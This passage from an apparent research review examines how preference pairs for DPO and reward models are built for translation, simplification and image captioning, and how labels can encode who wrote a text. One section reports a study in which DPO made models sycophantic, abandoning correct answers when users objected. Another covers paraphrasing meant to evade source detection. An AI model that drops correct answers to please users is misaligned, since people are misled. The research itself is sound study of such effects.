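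1. They aligned the English and Chinese editions of published books, paragraph by paragraph. This gave 60,000 training samples, to which they added 30,000 sentences from academic prose and novels.
2. They fine-tuned a version of Llama 2 with extra training in Chinese on a third of the data.
3. The fine-tuned model translated the remaining two thirds. The professional's translation became the chosen text and the model's became the rejected one.
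4. A reward model learned from these pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss, and reinforcement learning then trained the translation model to earn high reward.

The rejected texts are on-policy, so their mistakes are real ones. But nobody checked whether a given rejected translation contained a mistake.

In one direction between English and Chinese, bilingual judges preferred the new model's translation for 38% of sentences from WMT23, the 2023 test set of an annual translation competition, and the fine-tuned model's for 32%. On FLORES, a collection of professionally translated sentences, the figures were 56% and 26%. With GPT-4 as the judge, the gain was much larger on WMT23 (61.5% against 33.8%) and smaller on FLORES (50.3% against 41.7%).

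The meaning of the "human" label is less clear. Xu, Zhao and colleagues published three examples of their new model improving on the old one. In the first, the old model had reduced "the pharmaceutical compound acetylsalicylic acid, commonly known as aspirin" to "aspirin", and the new model restored the full name. In the second, the new model replaced a literal rendering of "a piece of cake" with a Chinese idiom. In the third, it chose a more wistful word for "ephemeral". Only the first example is about fidelity. The label also covers idiom, elegance and any habits of book translators that don't affect quality.

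When Xu, Zhao and colleagues started from the original Llama 2, which is much weaker in Chinese, the rejected translations got worse, so the pairs should have been easier to rank. Yet human judges preferred the fine-tuned model to the one trained on preferences. The researchers conclude that a reward model must be strong in a language to learn from such pairs. Another possibility is that the reward model learned to recognise the rejected translations by their clumsiness, without comparing them with the source. The experiment can't separate the two explanations, because changing the base model affected both the reward model and the rejected translations.

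More encouragingly, training on English-to-Chinese pairs alone also improved translation from English into French, Spanish, Russian and Arabic, as judged by GPT-4. For Arabic, GPT-4 rated the new model's translation better 56% of the time and the old model's better 36% of the time. Favoring particular Chinese phrases can't explain gains in other languages, so the model must have learned something more general, which could be fidelity or a tendency such as translating more fully.

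### A reward model that recognises the translator

Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *RIVAL*, used nearly the same design for Chinese video subtitles. The subtitles had no professional translations, so GPT-4o wrote the chosen translations, and Qwen2.5-7B, the model they wanted to improve, wrote the rejected ones. The reward model reached 99.5% accuracy.

They then trained Qwen to earn high reward. The reward kept rising, but the translations ended up worse than those of a model fine-tuned on GPT-4o's translations. Although the reward model could correctly rank almost any pair of the kind it had seen, it gave high scores to some translations that contained material absent from the subtitles, which is one of the most basic fidelity errors.

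Li and colleagues blame a shift in the data. The reward model had seen bad translations only from the untrained Qwen, and Qwen changed during training. This is surely part of the explanation, but the reward model could also have learned to tell the two models' texts apart, since GPT-4o wrote every chosen text and Qwen every rejected one. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (Sun, Yin and colleagues, 2025), classifiers given only a chatbot's answer could tell GPT-4o from another leading model 97% to 99% of the time. An accuracy of 99.5% is therefore about what a reward model might achieve by recognising which model wrote each text and ignoring the source.

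*RIVAL* addresses this by retraining the reward model after each round on the current model's translations, mixed with some older ones. GPT-4o's average rating of the translations was 3.13 before training and 3.26 after the first round, which is the ordinary method. It rose to 3.68 after the second round and fell to 3.53 after the third. Fine-tuning alone scored 3.46. These ratings probably make the method look better than it is, because the models had learned to translate like GPT-4o, which was also the judge. COMETKiwi, a separate model that scores a translation against its source, also rated the second and third rounds above fine-tuning, but by less than one point out of 100.

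### When the human translation is the worse one

So far the label has at least been plausible, but *Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Xu, Sharaf and colleagues, 2024) questioned it directly. GPT-4 and the paper's own 13-billion-parameter model, ALMA, translated 2,009 FLORES sentences for each language pair and direction. Two scoring models, KIWI-XXL and XCOMET, then compared each translation with its source, without using a reference translation. The table shows how often the machine translation outscored the human reference, averaged over five languages.

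| Direction | Translator | KIWI-XXL | XCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Into English | ALMA | 73% | 60% |
| Into English | GPT-4 | 79% | 54% |
| From English | ALMA | 42% | 35% |
| From English | GPT-4 | 49% | 38% |

The figures for translation into English overstate how well machine translations compare with the references. FLORES consists of English sentences and professional translations of them into the other languages, so in the first two rows the "reference" is the original and the "source" is a translation of it. A machine translation that follows this source closely can easily match it better than the original does.

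In the paper's own example, the reference reads "It is Martelly's fifth CEP in four years", and Xu, Sharaf and colleagues fault it for leaving out the full name of the CEP, Haiti's Provisional Electoral Council. In GPT-4's version, Martelly has been selected for the council for the fifth time in four years, which matches the Chinese sentence but is false. Michel Martelly was the president of Haiti, and the original English is about the fifth council formed under him. The Chinese translator had misunderstood it, so the reference is true but unfaithful to the Chinese. One could defend labelling either version "better", depending on whether the model is supposed to learn fidelity or factuality.

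The lower rows are the fair test because their references are human translations. Machine translations outscored them 35% to 49% of the time, too often to label the human translation as better in every pair. Xu, Zhao and colleagues found the same problem with United Nations documents. COMET, a scoring model from the same family as COMETKiwi, scored the human translation above their fine-tuned model's in only 50% of cases for French and 54% for Spanish.

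Machine translation has improved since then. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) looked at WMT campaigns in which annotators marked errors in the human reference the same way as in the competing systems' output. The reference ranked first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in none of three in 2024, when it placed between second and ninth. Depending on the language pair, 19% to 87% of reference segments had at least one marked error. Problems of style and fluency were the most common and were rarely serious. But every set of references also contained added content, and in the three sets with a separate category for names, wrong names made up 3% to 15% of the errors.

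Books may be an exception. *AI translation of literary texts is "fine", but readers still prefer human translations* (2026) has its main finding in its title. Xu, Zhao and colleagues mostly used books, so their assumption may have been sound for their own data. Still, readers can prefer a translated novel for many reasons, most of which have little to do with whether each sentence agrees with the original.

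Language models tend to favour machine translations over human ones. In *A Dataset for Probing Translationese Preferences in English-to-Swedish Translation* (2026), the models mostly favoured the machine's wording, even where it was obviously stilted. When the machine translations came from one particular system, the best model chose the human sentence 58% of the time. Training on pairs that always favour the human version has to reverse this preference, which may use up much of the training signal.

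### Letting a scoring model choose

Xu, Sharaf and colleagues dropped the assumption that the human text is better. For each source sentence they had three translations: the human reference, GPT-4's and ALMA's. They averaged the two scoring models' ratings, used the highest-rated translation as the chosen text and the lowest-rated as the rejected one, and discarded the third. Any of the three, including the human reference, could be chosen or rejected.

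Their training method, contrastive preference optimization (CPO), changes DPO in two ways. It drops the reference model and adds a likelihood term for the chosen text:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\beta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)+\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\big].$$

The second term is the kind of safeguard that Razin and colleagues found prevented the fall in refusals. It seems to matter here too, since Xu, Sharaf and colleagues report significant gains from adding it to ordinary DPO.

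They also tested artificial negatives, which they made by copying the chosen translation, deleting each word with a probability of 15% and swapping neighbouring words with a probability of 30%. The table gives average scores on WMT test sets.

| Training of ALMA | Into English: KIWI-XXL | XCOMET | From English: KIWI-XXL | XCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.50 | 86.74 | 82.66 | 92.76 |
| SFT on the chosen texts | 81.99 | 88.40 | 82.42 | 92.54 |
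| DPO | 81.36 | 86.58 | 82.07 | 92.25 |
| CPO, scrambled negatives | 82.18 | 88.23 | 83.13 | 92.80 |
| CPO, real negatives | 82.43 | 89.11 | 85.74 | 94.05 |

CPO with scrambled negatives did about as well as plain imitation of the chosen texts when translating into English, so the negatives contributed almost nothing. They helped slightly when translating from English, but real negatives helped far more. The scrambled pairs are all labelled correctly, because a translation with missing words is worse, but the model learns little about translation from them. This is probably because anyone can spot scrambled word order without reading the source.

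The same scoring models chose the training pairs and graded the results, so the gains could come partly from fitting those models rather than from better translation. When Xu, Sharaf and colleagues rebuilt the pairs with only one of the two models, scores from the other rose by a similar amount. Four bilingual annotators also found a modest improvement when they rated translations of 400 Chinese sentences from 0 to 6. The average rose from 4.86 to 5.16, and the new model's translation scored higher for 37.5% of sentences, lower for 22.2%, and the same for the rest.

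Individual labels are much less reliable than that average suggests. *Cross-Preference Learning for Sentence-Level and Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) describes a check of 200 English-to-Spanish training pairs that automatic metrics had labelled. Annotators who did not know the labels rated the chosen text higher in 112 cases, the two equal in 22, and the rejected text higher in 66, so about a third of the labels were reversed.

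A model can also learn the preferences of the metric used to label its training data. Since the human translations of United Nations documents were no better than the machine translations, Xu, Zhao and colleagues relabelled those pairs with COMET. After training, COMET favoured the new model's French translations of the WMT23 sentences by 54% to 42%, but GPT-4 favoured the old model's by 51% to 43%.

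People can't settle every dispute of this kind. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) reports that annotators' agreement on detailed error marking can be low and varies substantially with the marking scheme, language pair and subject. The same is true of language models that mark errors.

Wrong names are a common error in otherwise fluent translations. Kim and colleagues replaced names in reference translations and measured how the scores of the unchanged machine translations changed. Under XCOMET and another learned metric, MetricX, about a quarter of the machine translations scored higher against the altered reference than against the original. Under chrF, which counts shared sequences of letters, 98% did, and the average rise was 43 points on a scale of 100. They conclude that metrics can't detect a swapped name and that the simpler ones even reward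 it.

Name changes alone are unlikely to explain the chrF result. Putting "Pablo Picasso" in place of another painter can't make the rest of a sentence match better. For the score to rise by 43 points, the altered references must have shared far more wording with the machine translations than the clean ones did. GPT-5.5 produced the swaps and may have reworded the sentences as well. The rise was largest at the level where the fewest names had changed, which fits this explanation. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that swaps made by a language model may have a distinctive style. Their test may therefore have measured wording when it was supposed to measure content, a mistake that a preference model can also make.

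### How far rewriting hides its origin

A developer could try to remove such traces by rewriting the texts. Armstrong (2026), in *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing*, measured how well the traces survive. Seven language models wrote about companies' financial risks, and a classifier learned to identify which model wrote each passage, where guessing would be right 14% of the time. Another language model then rewrote the passages in four ways, and Armstrong tested the classifier again.

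| Passage | Word-based classifier | Neural classifier | Character-based classifier | Character-based, also trained on rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.7% | 96.0% | – | – |
| Round-trip translation | 96.7% | 78.7% | 96.3% | 99.8% |
| Paraphrase | 53.1% | 54.7% | 51.0% | 99.8% |
| Register of human filings | 29.0% | 9.4% | 49.0% | 99.3% |
| Written to evade detection | 46.9% | 48.9% | 44.7% | 99.6% |

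Rewriting into the human register changes the form of the original model's traces but does not remove them. Once the classifier had seen examples of the rewrites, it identified the original model almost without error (last column). In the first three columns of results, rewriting hides a lot and round-trip translation hides little.

The last column is the relevant one for preference training. A detector trained on original text has to recognise rewritten text that was absent from its training data, whereas a preference model trains on the rewritten text directly. If the rejected texts in a data set are paraphrases, the preference model has thousands of examples from which to learn what those paraphrases look like.

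The neural classifier's 9.4% is below chance, so its mistakes can't have been random. The rewriting model probably left marks of its own, which the classifier confused with those of one of the seven models. Another of Armstrong's tests supports this explanation. A classifier that could abstain when its confidence was low did so for nearly all the paraphrases, but for the passages in the human register it chose a single wrong model 41% of the time.

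Rewriting the generated passages barely changed how well they could be separated from human text. Armstrong compared them with paragraphs from annual reports that companies had filed by 2019. A generated passage scored as more machine-like than a human one over 99.99% of the time, however it had been rewritten. Armstrong points out a serious confound in this figure. The human texts were extracts from longer documents and the generated ones were summaries, so a classifier could succeed by telling a summary from an extract.

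Older results suggest that the confound matters. In *Your Large Language Models Are Leaving Fingerprints*, McGovern, Stureborg and colleagues (2024) found that simple classifiers separated human from machine text with an F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) of 0.99. The score fell to between 0.76 and 0.85 after paraphrasing. A near-perfect score of 0.9999 is unlikely when the human and machine texts serve the same purpose. A developer who pairs an expert's full paragraph with a model's condensed version builds Armstrong's confound into the training data.

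Sun and colleagues had GPT-4o mini rewrite answers from five chatbots, then trained classifiers on the rewritten text to identify which chatbot had produced each answer. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. Accuracy was about 97% on the original answers, 91.4% after paraphrase, 91.8% after translation into Chinese, and 58.1% after summarization.

Both vocabulary and content seem to identify which model wrote an answer. When Sun and colleagues shuffled the words of each answer, accuracy was still 88.9%, so vocabulary alone identifies a model quite well. But accuracy hardly fell after paraphrase and translation, which replace much of the vocabulary. The remaining trace must therefore be mostly content, meaning which points a model includes and how much detail it gives. GPT-4o, for example, tends to give long explanations, and Claude short, direct answers. Accuracy fell most after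 summarization, which removes detail.

In *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues, 2026), the traces were somewhat weaker. A simple classifier identified which of eight models, each from a different family, wrote a raw answer 81% of the time, compared with 12.5% by chance. Its accuracy fell to 72% after a full paraphrase, and to 56% when the researchers also stripped out formatting, punctuation, capital letters and the opening and closing words.

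None of these experiments rewrote an expert's text, as someone making synthetic negatives would. The expert has already selected the content of such a text, so the second kind of trace should be weaker. The rewriting model's vocabulary would still appear only in the rejected texts, and in all of them. Having the same model rewrite both texts would put its vocabulary in both, just as FactCC's back-translations appear under both labels.

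### When a new register changes the facts

Rewriting a text for a different reader has to drop some details and explain others, whereas a translation or paraphrase is meant to keep everything.

In *Evaluating Factuality in Text Simplification*, Devaraj, Sheffield and colleagues (2022) sorted the errors in simplified texts into insertions, deletions and substitutions. They found errors both in models' output and in the human-written simplifications in standard data sets, and existing automatic metrics missed them. A plain-language version written by an expert may therefore also not be faithful to the original.

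The plain-language version of the discharge summary about apixaban contains all three kinds of change. Besides adding an explanation and omitting the age, the letter replaces "AF" (atrial fibrillation) with the statement that the patient's heart "beats irregularly", a substitution that is easy to overlook. Many conditions make a heart beat irregularly, and most of them don't call for apixaban. If she repeats the phrase to a dentist or an emergency doctor, they won't learn her diagnosis. Whether this counts as an error depends on what the letter is for.

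Simplifying research findings can also remove their qualifications, which are often the hardest part to read. For example, a review might say, "Low-certainty evidence suggests that the drug may reduce relapses in adults." A simplifier might turn this into "The drug reduces relapses." This is shorter and clearer, but it turns a possibility into a fact and extends the claim to children. A preference pair with the original as the chosen text and this version as the rejected text would be labeled correctly for fidelity, but the rejected text would also be the simpler one. If most pairs in a data set were like this, a model could learn to treat plain language as a sign of error.

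One label can't express both a translation's fidelity and its suitability for the audience. *Beyond "To whom it may concern"* (2026), which studies translation for a specified audience, uses a language model as judge. The model receives the source, the audience instruction and the translation, and gives one score for translation quality and another for how well the text suits the audience. Its quality scores correlated with those of native speakers at above 0.86 for French and Indonesian, and at 0.73 or more for Khmer, Javanese and Ukrainian. With two scores, a judge can rate the apixaban letter as suitable for the patient but not for the cardiologist, and as equally faithful in both cases.

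### What each label can honestly mean

The table shows what a label can be taken to mean if nobody has checked the individual pair, and what would be needed to make it a fidelity label.

| How the pair was made | Meaning of the label without a check | Check needed for a fidelity label |
|---|---|---|
| Professional translation over a machine's | A professional wrote the chosen text | Someone finds an error of content in the rejected text and none as serious in the chosen one |
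| Highest-scored translation over the lowest-scored | A particular metric prefers it | People confirm the order, since a third of such labels may be reversed |
| Original over its round-trip translation | A tie, with stilted wording on one side | Someone finds a word that came back with a different meaning |
| Original over its paraphrase | A tie, with a model's wording on one side | Someone finds a changed or missing fact |
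| One register over another | The chosen text suits a named reader better | Someone compares both texts with the source, detail by detail |

The assumption in the first row is now often wrong for news in the major languages, though it was a fair guess for translated novels in 2024. It is the most tempting of the rows because "human" sounds like a standard of quality.

Evaluation models for translation differ in how they treat ties, or pairs of translations that people rated equal. *Remedy-R* (2025) describes a model that learns to rank two translations as people do, and it leaves ties out of the training data. The model in *PEAR* (2026) learns to predict the difference between two human ratings, so a tie has a target of zero. The second approach suits paraphrases better because a faithful paraphrase with a target of zero is a useful training example. The model is penalised whenever the change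 of wording changes its score.

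## How the model that writes the negatives shapes what is learned

In many of the data sets described so far, a professional or a strong model writes every chosen text and a weaker model writes every rejected one. The label then shows who wrote each text as well as which one is supposedly better, so the student (the model being trained) may learn traits of the writers that a reader would not notice in any single pair.

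### Sycophancy from neutral data

Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, traced one such trait through the training of OLMo 3, a language model whose developers released its training data and intermediate versions. The trait was sycophantic agreement, which means giving up a correct answer because the user objects to it.

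In their test, the model answers a multiple-choice question, and the user challenges the answer with one of eleven messages that don't suggest a different answer, such as "Are you sure?" or "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake". The sycophancy rate is the share of correct answers that the model then abandons. All 49 models had answered the 1,000 test questions correctly at first, so differences in knowledge can't explain the rates.

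OLMo 3's DPO data contain about 260,000 pairs. In nearly half of them, Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen text and Qwen3-0.6B, which has about a fiftieth as many parameters, wrote the rejected one. For most of the others, GPT-4.1 picked the chosen and rejected texts from the outputs of a pool of 23 models. The table shows the rates for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3.

| Training after SFT | Sycophancy rate |
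|---|---|
| None | 12.5% |
| Further SFT on the chosen texts | 21.3% |
| DPO, GPT-4.1's pairs only | 21.1% |
| DPO, all pairs | 31.6% |
| DPO, Qwen3-32B chosen over Qwen3-0.6B | 38.1% |
| DPO, Qwen3-0.6B chosen over Qwen3-32B | 0.6% |

The student seems to have learned mainly the difference between the two writers. Qwen3-32B, which wrote the chosen texts, abandons 13.6% of its correct answers, and Qwen3-0.6B, which wrote the rejected texts, abandons only 0.6%. Imitation of the chosen texts can't explain the student's highest rate, which exceeds Qwen3-32B's. Further SFT on the chosen texts produced less than half of DPO's increase, while six other training methods that contrast chosen and rejected texts gave rates of 32% to 45%.

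The mathematics of DPO suggests why. For a given prompt, let $p_C(y)$ be the probability that the writer of the chosen texts produces text $y$, and $p_R(y)$ the same for the writer of the rejected texts. Given one text from each, Bayes' rule says that the probability that $y_1$ is the chosen one is

$$\sigma\left(\log\frac{p_C(y_1)}{p_R(y_1)}-\log\frac{p_C(y_2)}{p_R(y_2)}\right).$$

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with $\log(p_C/p_R)$ as the reward, so this reward predicts the labels best, even if it has nothing to do with quality. Under DPO, the ideal student's probability for each text is the reference model's probability multiplied by $(p_C/p_R)^{1/\beta}$ and rescaled. Suppose the chosen writer uses a certain phrase in 3% of its texts, the rejected writer in 0.3%, and the student in 5% before training. DPO makes the phrase more common in the student's texts, although imitating the chosen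 writer would make it rarer.

Blank and colleagues approximated $p_C/p_R$ by the ratio of the two writers' sycophancy rates. They trained 15 students on pairs from different writers in the Qwen, OLMo 2 and Llama families. The logarithm of the ratio explained about three quarters of the variation in the students' sycophancy rates.

Some of the results don't fit. Qwen3-14B is slightly less sycophantic than Qwen3-4B (5.3% against 6.7%), so choosing its texts should have made the student a little less sycophantic than choosing Qwen3-4B's. Instead, the student's rate was 24.5% with Qwen3-14B as the chosen writer and 6.6% with the labels reversed. The two OLMo 2 models behaved as predicted, although the smaller of the two is the more sycophantic. The writers' size or ability therefore probably matters as well as their sycophancy.

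Qwen3-0.6B is also probably less likely to keep its answer than its rate suggests. When the user's message names a specific wrong answer, the model accepts it 59% of the time. It may keep its answer under the other messages only because it fails to produce an alternative. If so, the student partly learned to respond to a challenge instead of ignoring it.

A replication with another model, Tülu 3, also suggests that the trait passed to the student may be narrower than sycophancy in general. DPO on texts from the two Qwen models raised Tülu 3's sycophancy rate from 11.4% to 27.0% on the standard messages, but lowered it from 71.4% to 59.7% on messages that name a wrong answer. The choice of messages therefore reversed the direction of the change, although Blank and colleagues say that it does not affect their findings.

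### Why filtering did not help

A reviewer reading the pairs would have found little to remove. Only 4% of OLMo 3's pairs contain more than one user message, and the researchers found 11 in which the user corrects a fact. In those 11, both responses comply with the user, and the chosen one is the better answer.

The labels did not reward agreement in general either. A language model judged that 5.9% of the chosen texts and 6.4% of the rejected ones agreed with a view the user had expressed. When only one text in a pair endorsed a false belief, the label favored the other text 89% of the time. The labels on individual pairs therefore rewarded correcting the user, yet the student became more likely to abandon correct answers.

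Blank and colleagues tried two automatic methods of finding the pairs responsible:

- **Probe-based data attribution** uses the model's internal activations. The researchers measured how DPO had changed these activations on the test questions, then looked for training pairs whose chosen and rejected texts differed in the same direction. Removing the 60,000 closest matches did not reduce sycophancy. For a different unwanted behavior, earlier researchers had removed 30,000 pairs with this method and eliminated 63% of it.
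- **Logit-linear selection** measures how an instruction to yield to social pressure changes the probability of each text. It selects pairs in which the instruction favors the chosen text over the rejected one. Students trained on the top 25,000 pairs were at most three percentage points more sycophantic than students trained on 25,000 random pairs. Removing the top pairs did not help either.

The signal seems to be spread thinly over the whole data set. When the student was trained on random samples of the Qwen pairs, its rate was 14.3% with 10,000 pairs, 27.3% with 50,000 and 31.1% with 75,000, about the same as after DPO on the full set. If every pair contributes a little, removing 60,000 still leaves enough for the full effect.

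As a remedy, Blank and colleagues propose changing the writers. Developers can pair models with similar sycophancy rates, or have a judge choose from a large pool, as GPT-4.1 did for part of the data. Using a pool doesn't require knowing in advance which trait will cause trouble, but it still raised OLMo 3's sycophancy rate from 12.5% to 21.1%. Matching the writers works only for traits that someone has thought to measure. If an expert writes the chosen text and a model writes the rejected text, the two could differ in many ways that nobody has measured.

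### A stronger model's answers as safety data

In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared ways of choosing which models write the answers used to train a model to refuse harmful requests. They trained six models of 7 or 8 billion parameters with DPO, using the same 10,000 safety-related prompts each time and changing only the source of the answers. They then sent each trained model 100 harmful requests. GPT-4o rated the responses for harmfulness from 1 to 5, and a 5 counted as a successful attack. The table gives the attack success rates for three of the trained models, where lower is better.

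| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B-v0.3 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's | Student's own | 56% | 52% | 66% |
| A larger model's | Student's own | 50% | 62% | 68% |
| The one people preferred in an existing data set | Student's own | 64% | 56% | 68% |
| Best from 11 models | Worst from 11 models | 30% | 5% | 39% |
| Student's best | Student's worst | 16% | 3% | 29% |

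A reward model selected the best and worst answers in the last two rows. Student models that learned only from their own answers were the safest.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the students trained on GPT-4o's answers learned surface cues instead of safety. The training loss on those pairs fell almost to zero within a few steps, and a simple linear classifier could separate the chosen answers from the rejected ones almost perfectly. When both answers in each pair came from the student itself, the loss fell slowly and the classifier's scores for chosen and rejected answers overlapped. Across all the data sets, safety was best when the classifier separated the answers moderately well. Where it separated them very badly, the two answers probably differed too little, or the labels were too inconsistent, for the student to learn anything.

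The researchers did not find the cue. With pairs whose chosen answers came from the existing data set, the attack success rate was originally 51%. It was 49% after they equalised the average length of chosen and rejected answers, 60% after they removed formatting marks, and 53% after they kept only pairs whose answers were equally relevant to the prompt. A developer who balances the obvious features of expert and model texts might likewise leave a strong cue in place.

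The first three kinds of pair were labelled without comparing the two answers for safety, which may have been a problem in addition to surface cues. The students had already received some safety training, so in many pairs the rejected answer may have been just as safe as GPT-4o's. The pool of 11 models also mixed writers, but a reward model compared those answers, and the students were much safer. Labelling by writer therefore seems to do more harm than mixing writers.

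On general prompts, the source of the answers hardly affected the students' average scores on five benchmarks. But on one of them, TruthfulQA, all six students scored higher after training with GPT-4o's answers as the chosen texts than after training with their own. Mistral-7B-v0.3 scored 50% with GPT-4o's answers and 39% with its own, but on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, it scored 37% with GPT-4o's answers and 43% with its own. Training on a stronger model's answers may teach some truthfulness, but the F-DPO results suggested that a cautious tone also raises TruthfulQA scores.

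### Inserted errors in image descriptions

Models that describe images often mention objects that aren't in the image. The image is the source, so this is a failure of factual fidelity. Researchers have tried several ways of writing the negatives for such models.

Zhou, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Modalities in Vision Large Language Models via Preference Fine-tuning*, had GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images, add plausible mistakes to 17,000 correct captions and answers. They call this method POVID. One caption describes two men in a small boat, one of them watching television. In the altered version, the men have fishing poles and both are watching the television. The fishing poles are a typical error because they often appear with boats in training data.

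The student may make different mistakes from GPT-4V, so POVID adds a second kind of negative. It obscures the image with random noise and has the student predict each next word of the correct caption. With less visual information, the student relies more on which words usually occur together. For example, it may predict "fork" after "knife and" when the picture shows a plate. These predictions form another rejected text.

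In *Beyond Hallucinations*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2023) started from the student's own errors instead. In their method, HA-DPO, the student describes an image and GPT-4 corrects the description using detailed human annotations. The correction is in GPT-4's style rather than the student's. To prevent the student from learning this difference in style, GPT-4 then rewrites both texts, keeping the errors in one and the corrections in the other.

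Without the rewriting step, the student assigned clearly different probabilities to the two groups of texts, and it began to repeat the same word or sentence as training continued. With the step, the probabilities overlapped and the student stayed fluent. This is good evidence that the mismatch can damage training, but it doesn't show that the student learned to recognise errors once the mismatch was gone.

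Much of HA-DPO's most impressive gain could come from the model learning to say "no" more often. On a test that asks whether a given object is in an image, MiniGPT-4's accuracy rose from 51% to 86%. Before training, the model had answered "yes" to 99% of the questions, though half of the correct answers were "no". In free descriptions, the share of sentences with a hallucination fell only from 47.3% to 44.4%. For the other two models that Zhao and colleagues tested, that share fell by two or three points.

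### The argument from KL divergence

Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*, argue that such methods fail because their texts are off-policy, meaning that the student would be very unlikely to write them. Their argument starts from the penalty that keeps a model close to its starting point. The penalty is $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for a given prompt is

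$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

The argument then goes as follows:

1. Suppose the trained model should write a certain correction 10% of the time. If the reference model writes it 5% of the time, the correction adds $0.1\times\log 2\approx 0.07$ to the divergence.
2. If the reference model would write it only once in a billion times, it adds about 1.84. As the reference probability approaches zero, this number grows without limit.
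3. The model that best balances reward against the penalty will therefore give almost no probability to a text that the reference model would almost never write, however good the text is.
4. In DPO, the training signal fades before such a text becomes likely. Suppose a correction starts with a log-probability of −300 and the first updates raise it to −250. With $\beta=0.1$, its implicit reward is already 5. Even if the rejected text has not changed, the push on the pair has fallen to less than 1% of its maximum. But a text with a log-probability of −250 will still never appear in the model's output.

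Yang and colleagues conclude that DPO can never teach such a text. Strictly, this holds only if the reference model gives the text a probability of exactly zero, which language models rarely do. Their definition of "on-policy" is also hard to apply to long texts. It requires the text's total probability to exceed a small threshold, but a model that gives each of 200 words a probability of one half gives the whole text a probability of about $10^{-60}$, even if the model has just written it. The average log-probability per word, which they use in their experiments, is a more practical measure.

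### Moving the student towards the corrections

Their remedy, OPA-DPO, makes the corrections more likely before DPO begins. The student answers prompts about images, and GPT-4V corrects the errors with as few changes as possible. The student then trains with SFT on the corrected answers and on good reference answers. The fine-tuned model becomes the reference model for DPO, and the student's original answers become the rejected texts. The DPO loss has extra terms that train the student to use the image and keep the chosen texts from losing probability.

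Yang and colleagues tested several methods on LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open model that answers questions about images. The table shows the percentage of descriptions that contained a hallucination and the percentage of annotated objects that the descriptions mentioned.

| Training | Training examples | Descriptions with a hallucination | Objects mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 34.7% | 51.6% |
| HA-DPO | 6,000 | 35.6% | 52.1% |
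| POVID | 17,000 | 34.3% | 51.3% |
| RLAIF-V | 16,000 | 16.2% | 50.4% |
| OPA-DPO, SFT step only | 4,800 | 23.2% | 52.8% |
| OPA-DPO without the SFT step | 4,800 | 22.6% | 48.0% |
| OPA-DPO in full | 4,800 | 11.6% | 47.9% |

POVID and HA-DPO made almost no difference in this test. In RLAIF-V, the student writes both texts and another model selects the one with fewer errors. This keeps any other writer's style out of the pairs, but training doesn't correct errors that appear in both texts.

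The table can't show that on-policy data caused the differences between the methods, because they differ in too many other ways. The last two rows are a fairer test because they differ only in the SFT step, which halved the hallucination rate, from 27.5% to 12.8% for the 13-billion-parameter model. The SFT step also changed the model more than DPO did. On 200 heavily corrected answers, plain DPO moved the smaller model an average KL divergence of 0.039 per word from its starting point. The SFT step moved it 0.276, and DPO then moved it only 0.025 from the SFT model.

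The gain came with more omissions. After OPA-DPO, the descriptions mentioned 47.9% of the objects, down from 51.6%. The SFT step was not responsible, since coverage was just as low without it. Yang and colleagues note that the trained model avoids uncertain statements. A caption can probably do without a few objects, but a discharge letter that leaves out uncertain findings may be dangerous.

HA-DPO uses GPT-4 to rewrite both texts, which removes the difference in style but makes both unlike the student's own writing. By the on-policy argument, this is a weakness, because the student learns to avoid errors in sentences it would not have written. It would be better for the student to do the rewriting itself, as in the clinical method of Seethakantha and colleagues.

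### Experts who edit machine drafts

A developer can have an expert improve a model's text instead of having a model damage an expert's text. *Can AI writing be salvaged?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2024) describes LAMP, a collection of such pairs. Eighteen professional writers edited 1,057 paragraphs, mostly fiction, written by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B. They made 8,035 edits and labeled each with a category such as "cliché" or "awkward word choice". The edited paragraph is the chosen text and the model's draft is the rejected one.

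Both texts come from the same draft, so they share its plot and much of its wording. The student therefore has fewer irrelevant differences to learn from than it would with two independent texts. The edit log records where the texts differ and why the writer made each change.

A follow-up study, *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025), tested whether Pangram, a commercial detector of machine-written text, could pick the better of two paragraphs. Its choice matched the expert label every time when one paragraph was by a person and the other by a model, but only 56.5% of the time on LAMP's test pairs, where both paragraphs share an origin. A reward model can therefore score perfectly on human-versus-model pairs by detecting machine text, but that shortcut is of little use on LAMP.

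The researchers trained reward models on 1,000 LAMP pairs. The best one chose the expert-preferred paragraph in 72.6% of LAMP's test pairs and in 67.3% of pairs in which people had written both texts. The detector scored 47.3% on the human-written pairs, so the reward model must have learned to do more than recognise machine text. When the researchers applied a writer's edits one at a time, the reward model's median score rose by about 0.2 points per edit on a scale from 1 to 10, although the model had never seen a half-edited paragraph in training.

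Editing leaves traces of who wrote each text. The editor's words appear only in the chosen texts, and many of the phrases editors cut, such as "a sense of unease", are typical of language models. The best reward model also preferred the human text in 99.8% of human–machine pairs. That may be the right preference for fiction, but a model trained for factual fidelity should not prefer a false human sentence to a true machine one.

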